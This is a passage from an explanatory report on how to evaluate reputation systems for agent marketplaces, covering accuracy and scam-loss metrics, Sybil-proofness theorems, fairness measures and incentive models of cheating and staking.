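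AUC and P@1 can differ widely on long lists. Buyers in Ramji's study had an average of about 380 candidates each. If the right seller were always 20th on such a list, AUC would be 0.95 and P@1 would be 0. P@1 matters most for an agent that buys from the top seller, while AUC matters more for one that considers many sellers.

Kolonin and colleagues use the Pearson correlation between scores and true quality. With s for an agent's score and q for its quality, it is:

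correlation = Σ (s − mean s)(q − mean q) / √(Σ (s − mean s)² × Σ (q − mean q)²)

The correlation is 1 if the scores rise in a perfect straight line with quality, about 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they fall in a perfect straight line. System A gets 0.89 and System B gets 0.95, so B does better on this measure, while A does better on pairwise accuracy. The scammer's quality is far below everyone else's, so its score has a large effect on the correlation.

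Scores that correlate perfectly with sellers' true quality don't necessarily protect buyers. Scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.50 would have a perfect linear correlation with the five sellers' true quality, but buyers who choose in proportion to those scores would still make 12.5% of their purchases from the scammer.

A correlation below 1 doesn't show whether the system missed scammers or misjudged honest sellers. Kolonin and colleagues therefore add two weighted versions, which use weighted means and multiply each agent's terms in the sums by a weight. The weight is the agent's true quality in the version weighted towards good agents, and one minus that quality in the version weighted towards bad agents.

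The good-weighted correlation for System A is 1.0, because the scammer has a weight of zero and the other four scores are exactly right. For System B it is undefined, because B gives those four sellers identical scores. The bad-weighted correlations are 0.91 for A and 0.98 for B. By these measures, A is better at judging honest sellers and B is better at singling out the scammer.

Kolonin and colleagues calculate these correlations within each product category and then average them, weighted by sales. This suits buyers, who usually compare sellers of the same thing. But in a category with only two sellers, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless the sellers tie, so a few such categories can make the average erratic.

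### Sorting honest agents from cheats

A tester can also treat the score as a yes-or-no test, in which every agent above a threshold passes as honest. Kolonin and colleagues count an honest agent as the positive case, which gives:

precision = honest agents that pass / all agents that pass

recall = honest agents that pass / all honest agents

Low precision means scammers are getting through, and low recall means the system is turning honest sellers away. At a threshold of 0.4, System A passes all five sellers, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1. At a threshold of 0.55, both are 1. System B scores 1 on both measures at either threshold.

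Kolonin and colleagues set their threshold at 0.4 after searching for the value that best separated honest agents from scammers. An operator who doesn't already know which agents are scammers couldn't run that search, so the precision and recall reported in the paper are closer to a best case than to what an operator should expect in a live market.

Fraud detection often counts the scammer as the positive case instead, which can make the same result look different. Suppose a market has 80 honest sellers and 20 scammers, and a system passes all the honest sellers and 10 of the scammers. With honest sellers as the positive case, precision is 0.89 and recall is 1. With scammers as the positive case, precision is 1, because everyone the system rejected was a scammer, but recall is 0.5.

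In that market, a system that passed everyone would still have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1. Precision also weights every seller that passes equally, regardless of how much each one sells. A scammer that gets through and takes half the market's sales lowers precision no more than one that sells nothing.

### Scam resistance

Two of Kolonin and colleagues' measures count money:

loss to scam = honest buyers' spending on scammers / all spending by honest buyers

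profit from scam = scammers' earnings from honest buyers / scammers' own spending

If honest buyers spend $1,000 in proportion to System A's scores, the scammer receives $143 and the loss to scam is 14%. If the scammer spent $100 on fake purchases to raise its score, its profit from scam is 143/100, or 1.43. If it spent $1,000, its profit from scam is 143/1,000, or 0.14.

A scammer may still make money when the figure is below 1, because the money it spends on fake purchases returns to it. With fees of 2%, $1,000 of fake purchases costs the scammer only $20, and it earns $143. Profit from scam is therefore useful for comparing systems that face the same fake purchases, but it doesn't show whether the scam makes money.

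Attack cost is better for that, because it counts only what the attacker can't recover. In Ramji and colleagues' version, a payment between the attacker's own accounts costs only the network fee, and a payment to anyone else costs the full amount plus the fee. The attack cost is the smallest total that moves the attacker's seller to position k or higher on a buyer's list. It depends heavily on k, since reaching the top 25 can be much cheaper than reaching first place. A test should also compare the cost with what the attacker could gain, so Ramji and colleagues report it as a share of the targeted buyers' total spending.

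The attack-cost measure covers only attackers who raise their own rating with payments. It leaves out bad-mouthing, and it assumes that the attacker's seller has never served an honest buyer, so it also excludes build-up-and-cheat attacks. A high attack cost therefore doesn't show that a system resists either attack.

In *DART*, Salehi-Abari and White call a trust model vulnerable to an attack if a malicious agent with full or partial knowledge of the model can pass as trustworthy and also earn more than trustworthy agents do. A model that isn't vulnerable to an attack is *exploitation resistant* to it.

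A test can distinguish three levels of vulnerability to an attack. At the low level, the attack works only for some settings of the model, and the attacker must know those settings. At the medium level, it works for any settings, but the attacker still needs to know them. At the high level, it works even if the attacker doesn't know them. A model with only low-level vulnerability is partially resistant, and its operator may be able to fix the problem by changing the settings.

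Because the definition compares earnings, whether a system meets it can depend on what honest work costs. Suppose buyers accept any score of 0.5 or more and choose in proportion to score. The scammer in System A earns more than any honest forecaster if an honest forecast costs 60% of its price to produce, but less than the average honest forecaster if it costs 20%. The definition also covers one attack at a time, so a claim that a system is "exploitation resistant" is incomplete unless the attack is specified.

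### Accuracy and resistance together

Ramji and colleagues argue that neither accuracy nor attack cost means much without the other, using a constant rating as their example. A system that gives every agent a score of 0.5 can't be manipulated, because no payment or false rating changes a score. But its AUC is also 0.5, so buyers who use it are choosing at random. The opposite case is a system that ranks agents almost perfectly until someone spends a few cents on fake purchases.

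This trade-off has some basis in theory. IGERT, a US graduate research programme, summarises a 2008 proof by Resnick and Sami about recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. Any such system that is robust against n fake raters must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information, about log n, from each genuine rater. The loss is never zero, but it grows slowly. Protecting against a thousand fake raters means discarding only about three times as much information as protecting against ten.

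Testers often measure a reputation system's accuracy in a market without attackers and its resistance to attack in another market with them. These tests don't measure how well the system ranks honest sellers during an attack, when buyers most need the ranking.

### How buyers use the score

Most of the examples so far assume that buyers choose in proportion to score. Kolonin and colleagues also tested buyers who always choose the highest-scoring seller, and buyers who choose at random among sellers above a threshold. These rules give the following results for the five forecasters.

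| How buyers choose | System A: average quality | System A: loss to scam | System B: average quality | System B: loss to scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0% | 0.75 | 0% |
| In proportion to score | 0.66 | 14% | 0.75 | 0% |
| At random above 0.4 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.75 | 0% |
| At random, without scores | 0.60 | 20% | 0.60 | 20% |

System A is better for buyers who always take the highest score, and System B is better for buyers who use either of the other rules. With a threshold of 0.4, System A is no better than having no scores. A tester who tries only one rule can therefore recommend the wrong system for buyers who use another.

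The rule buyers use to choose sellers also affects which ratings the system collects next. If every buyer goes to the highest-scoring seller, the others receive no new ratings, and a good newcomer may never make its first sale. Kolonin and colleagues raise this concern about their own results for this rule, because no sellers joined or left during their simulation. They also found that scores tracked honest sellers' quality less closely under this rule than when buyers chose in proportion to score.

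### Harm to honest sellers and newcomers

A strict system can reduce losses to scammers simply by driving many sellers away, including honest ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, measure both effects in a simulated market where language models write product listings and often invent features:

consumer harm = share of buyers who choose a listing they would have passed over had they seen only its true features

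honest-seller damage = share of an honest seller's sales lost to false complaints

welfare = −(consumer harm + honest-seller damage)

The best possible welfare is 0, which a system with perfect information would reach. Adding consumer harm to the damage to honest sellers treats one percentage point of misled buyers as equal to one percentage point of an honest seller's lost sales. A rule with 10% consumer harm and no damage to honest sellers has the same welfare as one with 2% harm and 8% damage, although buyers and sellers would disagree about which is better. Testers should report both parts as well as the total.

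The false complaints in Yang's market come from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Rivals who file false complaints on purpose can choose their target and timing, so a system that copes with mistakes may still be vulnerable to such bad-mouthing.

A test should measure results for newcomers separately, such as the share of honest newcomers who make a sale within a month, or how many sales they need before their score reflects their quality. An average over all sellers can look good even when the system shuts newcomers out, because established sellers make most of the sales.

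Some tests leave out the cold start. Ramji and colleagues' accuracy test includes only sellers that at least two buyers have already paid. Wierzbicki and Nielek (2011), in *Fairness Emergence in Reputation Systems*, simulated an auction site in which each seller's first five transactions counted toward its score but not toward anyone's recorded income. They argue that a real site would already have a history for most sellers. When they removed this warm-up, the benefit they were measuring, a fairer spread of income among buyers, disappeared. Results obtained after a warm-up apply only to sellers with a record, so they don't describe a market's first week.

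### Buyer welfare and fairness

Kolonin and colleagues measure buyer welfare, which they call utility, as the average rating that honest buyers give their purchases. Unlike loss to scam, this measure reflects the quality of honest sellers' work. But it counts every purchase equally, regardless of price. If a buyer gives ten one-cent forecasts a rating of 1 and a $100 forecast a rating of 0, the buyer's average rating is 0.91, although it has lost 99.9% of the money it spent. The average also depends on the rating scale, so researchers can use it to compare systems within one simulation but not across simulations with different scales.

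Total gains can also mislead if they include those of dishonest agents. Wierzbicki and Nielek varied how often honest agents reported being cheated, from never to always. With more reporting, honest agents gained more and dishonest agents gained less. These changes cancelled out, so the total hardly changed, and complaints would have looked useless from the total alone.

Even a total for honest agents alone doesn't show how evenly they share the gains. Wierzbicki and Nielek measure this with a Lorenz curve, which plots the running total of agents' incomes from poorest to richest. Incomes of 0, 2 and 4 give running totals of 0, 2 and 6, while incomes of 1, 2 and 3 give 1, 3 and 6. Both total 6, but the second curve is higher until the end, so the second distribution is fairer.

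The usual summary of such a curve is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same income and rises with inequality. If three agents have incomes of 1, 2 and 3, and the richest agent's income rises to 5, the coefficient rises from 0.22 to 0.33, although no agent has become poorer. Wierzbicki and Nielek therefore prefer the area under the Lorenz curve, which grows in this case. They consider it together with the total, because a larger area doesn't always mean a fairer distribution.

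They then had the dishonest sellers in their auction site either cheat all buyers with the same probability or cheat only the inexperienced buyers, who were a minority. The buyers' total gains were almost the same, at 27,781 and 28,361, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the area under the curve, on their scale, fell from 0.85 to 0.78 because a small group now bore the losses, which a test that reported only average welfare would not show.

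Equal income is a sensible goal only for agents with equal claims to it, such as sellers of the same quality. System B gives all four honest forecasters the same sales, which is unfair to the best one. Kolonin and colleagues use "equity" to mean that the system assesses each participant's quality correctly, and by that standard System A treats the honest forecasters better than System B does.

The effect of a reputation system on fairness also depends on how much choice buyers have. In another of Wierzbicki and Nielek's simulations, more frequent complaints increased the area under the curve when agents could pick the best of three random partners. When agents could only accept or refuse one random partner, complaints made no significant difference, because refusing a cheat meant losing the chance to trade.

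### Speed of reaction and running cost

A tester can measure reaction speed by having a good seller start cheating and counting its bad sales until its score falls below the level that buyers accept. A forgetting factor, like the one in the beta score, lowers this count. Counting the money lost is better, because a cheat can save its bad service for its largest sales. The tester should also count how often an honest seller with a run of bad luck falls below the same level, since this tends to happen more often in systems that react faster.

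Hazard and Singh (2013), in *Macau*, instead study a seller that adjusts its service to its current score in order to earn as much as possible. They plot its next score against its current one and look for a fixed point, where the score stays the same. They then apply four criteria:

- *Monotonicity:* sellers that are worth more to a patient buyer should end up with scores at least as high as the others'.
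- *Unambiguity:* there should be only one fixed point, so that a seller's final score doesn't depend on its starting score.
- *Accuracy:* a wrong score should move close to the fixed point in one step. Hazard and Singh measure the average distance that remains, as a share of the whole scale.
- *Convergence:* errors near the fixed point should shrink quickly. If the slope of the plot there is 0.5, the error halves with each step. If it is 0.9, halving the error takes about seven steps, and if it is above 1, the error grows.

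Unambiguity matters most to newcomers. If a system has one stable point near the top of the scale and another near the bottom, two identical sellers can end up with very different scores because one started slightly lower. Monotonicity is harder to achieve than it seems. Hazard and Singh found that a beta score fails to distinguish sellers when their pay is proportional to their score, because every seller then does best by letting its score fall.

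A test should measure what it takes to run the system, including computing, storing and sending scores, and any fees for checking the work. One of Ramji and colleagues' formulas requires solving a network-flow problem for every seller on a buyer's list. Another requires most of the computation only once per buyer, followed by a quick calculation for each seller. Outside checks can cost far more than the purchase. The median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent, and they note that some evaluation services have minimums of around a dollar.

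### The baseline and the attacker

Without a baseline, a loss to scam of 14% could be good or bad. Buyers choosing at random among the five forecasters would lose 20%, so System A prevents less than a third of the loss. Reputation systems can also increase losses, because a scammer that inflates its score attracts buyers who would otherwise find it only by chance. In some of Kolonin and colleagues' simulated markets, honest buyers lost more with the scores than without them.

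The baseline should be realistic too. In Kolonin and colleagues' baseline, buyers try unfamiliar sellers at random but remember the ones that disappointed them. The comparison therefore shows what shared scores add to private experience. Scammers in this baseline still pay for purchases even though there is no score to raise, which makes scamming look less profitable than it would be if they saved the money.

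The choice of attack can decide which system scores higher. In *COMPARS*, Choo, Jiang and Yu argue that testing two systems against the same fixed attack is unfair, because each may resist one attack and fail against another. The latest-rating formula did this in Schlosser's comparison. They would compare how each system performs under the attack that works best on it, which requires an attacker that knows the formula and adapts to it.

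Suppose buyers refuse sellers whose beta score, again with a forgetting factor of 0.9, is below 0.6. A scripted seller that builds up a good score and then cheats everyone soon loses its customers, so the system appears to work. But a seller that knows the formula can cheat every third buyer indefinitely, because two good ratings after each bad one keep its score above 0.6.

Yang and colleagues include an attacker of this kind. Their penalty ignores complaints up to a certain rate, to protect honest sellers from mistaken ones. Suppose that 5% of satisfied buyers and 55% of misled buyers complain, and that the system ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%. A seller that knows this can mislead 5% of its buyers without penalty, because its complaint rate is then 0.55 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 7.5%. A test in which dishonest sellers don't adjust to the threshold would miss this remaining harm.

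The tester also has to specify the attacker's goal. Choo and colleagues give two possible goals: earning as much as possible in a given period, and reaching a profit target as quickly as possible. With a long enough period, the first goal favours the seller that cheats every third buyer. The second can favour one that cheats everyone at once, regardless of the damage to its reputation.

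## What can be proved about false identities

A simulation tests a reputation system against the attacks its designers thought of, while a proof can cover every attack of a given kind, but only in a market that meets the proof's assumptions. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) treats whitewashing, Sybil attacks and careless or dishonest feedback as three separate problems and gives a simple model for each. The theorems below mostly concern the first two, which both depend on new identities being easy to get.

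### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation is possible when anyone can drop a bad name at no cost. Their model is a game played in rounds by a large population. Each round pairs the agents at random, and each agent cooperates or cheats. An agent's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
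|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent cheats | 2 | 0 |

After each round, a share α of the agents leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see what each name has done, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old agent with a new name.

If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone honest: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last round, and cheat anyone who broke it. An agent that cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round if it is still there. If the chance that it leaves before then is α = 0.1, its expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than it gains by cheating.

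This rule fails when names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and receive good treatment again. Everybody could instead stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. This works in theory, but a single malicious agent or mistyped command would end all cooperation. Punishing everyone for only a few rounds doesn't help either, because in a large market somebody makes a mistake in nearly every round.

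Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats it. An agent that changes its name then loses 2 if it meets a veteran who collects dues, and 1 if it meets another newcomer, whom it could have cheated as a veteran. With α = 0.1, the average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The agent has a 0.9 chance of still being there to take that loss, so its expected loss is 1.71. Cheating gains it 1, so veterans need to collect dues in only 1/1.71, or 58%, of rounds.

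The dues are wasteful. A veteran and the newcomer it cheats earn 1 between them, when they could have earned 2. Averaged over the population, the payoff per round falls from 1 to:

1 − α / (2 − α)

At α = 0.1 this is 0.947, a loss of about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and α is below 0.3. The proof has two main steps. First, veterans must on average expect to do better than newcomers by enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again. Second, the least wasteful way to create that gap is to move value from newcomers to veterans. Limiting newcomers to small deals at first wastes more value, because nobody receives what they give up. Charging dues only after rounds with an unusual amount of cheating would not reduce the loss much either, because one agent's cheating barely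 changes the total.

How much this matters depends on turnover. Over its whole life, an agent loses about half of what it earns from one honest deal, which is negligible if it makes hundreds of deals but serious if it makes three. The amount also depends on the game's payoffs, since cheating once gains no more than one honest deal. A forecaster that can collect prepayment for a whole frost season and disappear has much more to gain, so the dues would have to be higher or last longer.

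Dues for newcomers have taken several forms in real markets. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers at once. Among people trading cards for the game *Magic*, traders without a reputation had to send their cards first.

### Fees, deposits and permanent names

An entry fee can replace the dues. The fee only transfers money, so newcomers can receive good treatment from the start. If the operator shares the fees among existing members, a typical agent gets its money back over time. But agents that stay only briefly don't, and others may stay just to collect the payments.

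Fees for new names can shut out honest agents if the operator keeps the money. Friedman and Resnick consider a market in which each agent has a chance α = 0.1 of leaving after each period, and money matters a hundred times less to rich agents than to poor ones. An agent gains 1 by cheating and has a 0.9 chance of staying and having to pay for a new name, so the fee must be about 111 to deter rich agents. A poor agent can expect to earn at most 10 in its lifetime, so it won't join at that price. A fee low enough for poor agents would let rich ones profit from cheating.

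Someone has to decide who cheated if only cheats forfeit their deposits, though this seems fairer. Sybil identities also complicate the penalties. Chitra, Penna and Schneider (2025), in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, study networks in which the operators who help run a blockchain take on further duties and can lose their deposits for misconduct. An attacker can keep some of its identities out of an attack, or attack with several at once. Chitra and colleagues prove that no rule for confiscating deposits deters both.

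Friedman and Resnick prefer names that an owner can't replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person one certified pseudonym per market, and agents treat anyone with an uncertified name as a cheat. Owners therefore choose to get certified, and cooperation returns to the level possible with permanent names, without dues or a fee.

A blind signature lets the intermediary certify a pseudonym without being told whose it is. Friedman and Resnick compare it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The owner puts a letter naming the new pseudonym inside and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. An owner can still apply through other people, and the intermediary can guess whose pseudonym is whose if a new one appears right after an application.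 A certificate valid across many markets makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also links activities that an owner may have good reason to keep separate.

According to Douceur's result on Sybil attacks, as Prost summarises it, a network without a central authority to vouch for identities can't prevent such attacks, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. For example, if creating an identity requires solving a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour, an attacker with a hundred computers can create a hundred identities in that hour. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same time, an attacker with even one computer can create a new identity every hour.

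### Copying the trust graph

If a system can't keep out false identities, it needs a formula that agents can't exploit by creating them. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* formula meets this requirement. A formula is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on its position in the graph of who trusts whom, not on its name. The plain average and the beta score are both symmetric.

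In the proof, an attacker copies the whole trust graph. Suppose there are four forecasters, A, B, C and D. A and C trust B, B trusts A, and nobody trusts D. Almost any sensible formula ranks B first and D near the bottom. D then creates four Sybil identities, A′, B′, C′ and D′, which trust one another in the same pattern. B′ now has the same position in the copy as B has in the original, so a symmetric formula must give them the same score, and D controls an agent that is tied for first place. If D makes 99 copies of the original graph, a buyer who picks at random among the leaders has a 99% chance of picking one of D's.

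This attack works against any symmetric formula, however complicated, unless the formula gives everyone the same score, in which case D has no higher score to reach. The proof assumes that D can see the graph and that statements of trust are free. If each statement requires a purchase, D loses the transaction fees, so the attack is still possible but may be expensive.

*Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric formulas remain vulnerable even if the attacker can add only one identity instead of copying the whole graph. Formulas that are not symmetric can also be vulnerable. EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents is not symmetric, because scores depend on which agents are pre-trusted. In the earlier example, where A is pre-trusted and trusts only B, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.44 when there are no Sybils. If B adds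 one Sybil, C, and passes its trust to C instead of back to A, B still scores 0.44, but A drops to 0.20, below B's score.

### Trust from one agent's viewpoint

Copying fails if every score starts from a particular viewer. Suppose the orchard's agent trusts A from its own experience. Then a path of trust leads from the orchard's agent through A to B, but no path leads to B′. D can also copy the orchard's agent, but the real one still starts from its own links.

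One way to compute such a score is *maximum flow*. It treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and an agent's score is the most that can flow to it from the viewer. For example, suppose the orchard's agent trusts P up to 5 and Q up to 4. P trusts a forecaster, F, up to 3, and Q trusts F up to 6. At most 3 can reach F through P and at most 4 through Q, so F scores 7.

A *cut* is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from the viewer to F. There are four ways to block both routes with one link each:

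| Links removed | Total capacity |
|---|---|
| Orchard to P, orchard to Q | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Orchard to P, Q to F | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| P to F, Q to F | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| P to F, orchard to Q | 3 + 4 = 7 |

The smallest total, 7, is the *minimum cut*, and it always equals the maximum flow. This is why Sybil identities can't raise F's score. If F creates 200 of them and they all trust F without limit, they are still on F's side of the cut. Any flow from the orchard's agent to F or a Sybil has to cross those two links first, so none of them can score more than 7. Loiseau calls a formula *value-sybilproof* if no Sybil can score higher than the attacker could by itself.

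But each of the 200 can also score 7. A buyer willing to risk 7 on every agent with that score could lose 201 × 7 = 1,407 to one owner. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the total gain of an attacker's identities with the honest work the attacker did to earn trust. It calls an attack "strongly beneficial" if the ratio of gain to work can grow without limit as the attacker adds identities, and it shows that maximum flow allows such attacks.

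To prevent this attack, they require that the total score of any identities that depend on the same agent for their trust be no higher than one of them would get alone. F's 200 Sybils would then have to share a score of 7. Ten honest newcomers endorsed only by F would also have to share a score of 7, an average of 0.7 each. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gives some honest agents lower scores than their work deserves. Some voting systems set a similar limit by calculating one flow to all the voters together, so the number of fake votes can't exceed the capacity of the links from honest agents to the attacker's group.

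Maximum flow also lets an attacker gain rank by lowering others' scores. Suppose the viewer trusts V up to 5 and U up to 3, and V trusts U up to 4. U scores 3 + 4 = 7 and V scores 5. If V withdraws its trust, U drops to 3 and V ranks first. V can get the same result with a Sybil, by receiving trust under one name and endorsing U under another that nobody trusts. Stannat and colleagues describe maximum flow as safe against Sybil attacks on rank, but this example contradicts them, and Loiseau lists maximum flow as unsafe.

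PathRank, which Loiseau lists as safe in both respects, scores agents by the shortest path of trust from the viewer. An agent that ranks above V is closer to the viewer than V is, so its shortest path can't run through V, and V can't break it. V's Sybils are all farther away than V. The drawback is that only one path counts, so a forecaster with ten independent endorsements ranks no higher than one with a single endorsement at the same distance.

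Another approach is to limit losses directly. Christiano (2016) gives a protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* under which the worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions per user and doesn't depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes conflict. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that no reputation system can be generalizable, trustless (free of any trusted authority) and Sybil-resistant all at once.

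### Three axioms that conflict

Even without false identities, reasonable requirements for a ranking can conflict. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Reputation Systems*, starts with a graph of endorsements and states three axioms:

- *Generality:* the rule must produce a ranking for every possible graph.
- *Transitivity:* an agent with stronger supporters must rank higher. One group of supporters is stronger than another if each member of the weaker group can be paired with a different member of the stronger group who ranks at least as high, and either one of them ranks strictly higher or the stronger group has someone left over.
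- *Weak monotonicity:* if transitivity doesn't settle the order of two agents, the rule may put one above the other only if at least one of its supporters outranks one of the other's.

Four agents are enough to show that no rule satisfies all three. A endorses B, B endorses C, and both C and D endorse A. Nobody endorses D, so D comes last.

A must rank above C. If C ranked at least as high as A, B would have to rank above C, because otherwise A's supporters (C and D) would be stronger than C's only supporter (B), and A would rank above C. B would therefore also rank above A. But then C's supporter (B) would outrank B's supporter (A), so C would have to rank above B, which is a contradiction.

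A must therefore rank above C. If B ranked above A, C's supporter would again outrank B's, so C would rank above B and therefore above A. If B tied with A, B and C would have equal supporters and would tie, so C would also be tied with A. The only order left is A, B, C, D. But A's supporters, C and D, both rank below B's supporter, A, so ranking A above B would violate weak monotonicity.

Any two of the axioms can hold together. A rule that ranks everyone equally satisfies generality and weak monotonicity, but it is useless. If generality is dropped, a rule can leave the difficult graphs unranked. Tennenholtz gives a more useful method that drops weak monotonicity. It ranks agents by their number of supporters, then breaks ties by how highly those supporters rank. Here A comes first with two supporters, and B beats C because A outranks B.

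Designers may lose little by giving up weak monotonicity, since Tennenholtz notes that many minor supporters might reasonably outweigh one important supporter. The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle than Cheng and Friedman's. But the method that satisfies the other two axioms is symmetric and begins by counting supporters, so D could take first place with three Sybil endorsements.

Complaints need different axioms, because a complaint from an unreliable agent should count for less. If A complains about B and B complains about C, then A ranks first, C second and B last. Tennenholtz proves that the three corresponding axioms also cannot all hold together, but any two can.

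### What attackers can do without false identities

None of these theorems prevents an agent from earning trust honestly and then cheating. In the maximum-flow example, F may have earned its score of 7 by selling good forecasts. The minimum cut limits how much Sybils can add to that score, but it doesn't stop F from using the score to cheat. Friedman and Resnick avoid the problem by assuming that agents don't know when they will leave. An agent that knows it is in its last round gains 1 by cheating and can't be punished afterward. They also assume that the public record is accurate, which rules out bad-mouthing.

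Real agents can collude as well. Suppose the orchard's agent also trusts G up to 5, and F pays G for an endorsement of 5. F's score rises from 7 to 12 without any false identities, because G's standing is genuine. The orchard's agent can stop trusting G once it discovers the deal, but the maximum-flow guarantee applies to the graph as it stands, so it doesn't cover what F takes before then.

Making a score harder to manipulate can also make it less informative about honest agents. Prost proposes scoring an agent by the lowest of several signals, so that an attacker has to inflate all of them. In Prost's simulations on synthetic data, collusion rings and networks of fake identities lost rank once they manipulated more than a little, but honest accounts' ranks matched their quality less closely than when the signals were combined in other ways. For example, one honest forecaster might score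 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for endorsements, and another 0.5 and 0.4. An average ranks the first higher, 0.60 to 0.45, while the minimum ranks the second higher, 0.4 to 0.3, although the first may have few endorsements only because it is new.

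## When reputation makes honesty pay

Whether a seller gains by building up a good score and then cheating depends on how much future income the score brings. Suppose a forecaster earns 10 a round from honest trade and has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that it values income of 10 in the next round at 9 today. Its honest income is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If it cheats, it gets 40 at once, earns nothing for a while, and has its full income back after k rounds:

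value of cheating = 40 + 0.9^k × 100

Cheating is worth 112.9 if the seller's income recovers in three rounds (k = 3), which is more than honesty is worth, but only 93.1 if recovery takes six rounds (k = 6), which is less. The break-even point is just under five rounds. A seller that recovers in three rounds can also cheat again each time its income returns, which would be worth about 148. Friedman and Resnick's dues for newcomers deter cheating by making recovery more expensive.

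### A model of the temptation to cheat

The example treats the gain from cheating as fixed, but a seller with a better reputation can usually steal more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller whose honest income and gain from cheating both grow with its reputation.

In this model, a seller's reputation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, is the seller's average score, and the maturity, M, measures how much recent evidence supports that score. Together they determine demand, v(F, M), which is the value of the business that buyers entrust to the seller each round. The numerical tests use v = √(F × M), so a seller with a score of 0.9 attracts business worth 0.9 if its maturity is also 0.9, but only 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1.

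An honest seller earns a fee, f, on each unit of business and chooses how much effort to make. Effort costs money now and pays off only through a better score later:

next F = (1 − λ) × F + λ × (feedback earned by this round's effort)

Here λ sets how quickly the score reacts. Maturity changes in a similar way, at a speed ρ, and grows with the seller's activity.

A cheating seller instead takes a share, θ, of the business entrusted to it. It pays a reset cost to re-establish itself and continues from a worse position, either under a new name or under the old name with a lower score. The deviation is one-off in the sense that the seller chooses afresh in the next round. With β as the discount factor, cheating is optimal when:

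θv − reset cost + β × (future value after cheating) > fv − cost of effort + β × (future value after honesty)

The right-hand side uses the most profitable level of effort. Both future values assume that the seller keeps making its best choice, so Gatta and colleagues have to solve for all combinations of F and M at once. They call the difference between the two sides the seller's *temptation*.

### Why a better reputation can tempt

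The trade-off is easiest to see when scores and maturity hardly change from round to round, because effort then has no effect on the score and can be left out of the calculation. In one of the paper's settings, the fee is 6%, a cheat can take 70%, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the most trusted seller handles $100 a round, the reset cost is $5 and a newcomer handles $1.

That top seller earns $6 a round by being honest, which is worth $60 over time. If it cheats, it takes $70, pays $5 to start again as a newcomer, and has future earnings worth about $0.54. The total is $65.54, so cheating is more profitable. A seller that handles $40 a round stays honest, because honesty is worth $24 and cheating $23.54. The break-even point is about $45 a round, and sellers above it, which buyers trust most, do better by cheating.

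Each extra dollar of business earns a seller 70 cents from cheating or 60 cents, over time, from staying honest. A better reputation therefore makes cheating more tempting, and only the reset cost keeps small sellers honest. If the discount factor is 0.925 instead, the same fees are worth 80 cents, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting, and no seller gains by it. In this limiting case, a better reputation encourages honesty when f / (1 − β) is greater than θ and cheating when it is smaller. Buyers can help by lowering θ, for example by paying for one forecast at a time instead of a whole season.

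Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, on a grid of 300 reputation levels by 300 maturity levels. With the speeds λ and ρ at 0.001, the boundary between honest and cheating sellers almost matched the simple calculation. As the speeds rose to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, the boundary moved further away, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. The dollar figures above are therefore a guide only for scores that change slowly.

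Cheating was optimal in fewer situations when sellers were more patient. It was also generally optimal in fewer situations when cheats had to restart under a new name than when they could keep the old one. Such whitewashing is usually the problem, but here a cheat that kept its name lost only the share λ of its score and kept the record behind it. With λ = 0.1, a seller with a score of 0.9 would still have 0.81 after stealing from its customers. A real cheat can choose whichever option is better, so a designer has to penalize both.

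The model assumes that cheating always damages the seller's reputation and that feedback reflects effort exactly. A forecaster that sends plausible guesses may go undetected for some time, which makes cheating more attractive than these results suggest.

### Stakes

A stake is money that an agent deposits and loses if it is found to have cheated. Gatta and colleagues set it as a share, s, of the seller's business. The stake reduces the gain from cheating from θv to (θ − s)v. Honest sellers also lose the return, a, that they could have earned on the locked money, so their income before effort falls from fv to (f − as)v.

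Suppose the top seller in the example must stake 10% of its business and could have earned 3% a round on that money. Honesty is now worth $57 and cheating $55.51, so the seller stays honest, as does every smaller one. A stake of about 8% would be just enough, because future income provides most of the deterrence. If sellers cared only about the current round, the stake would have to be about 61%.

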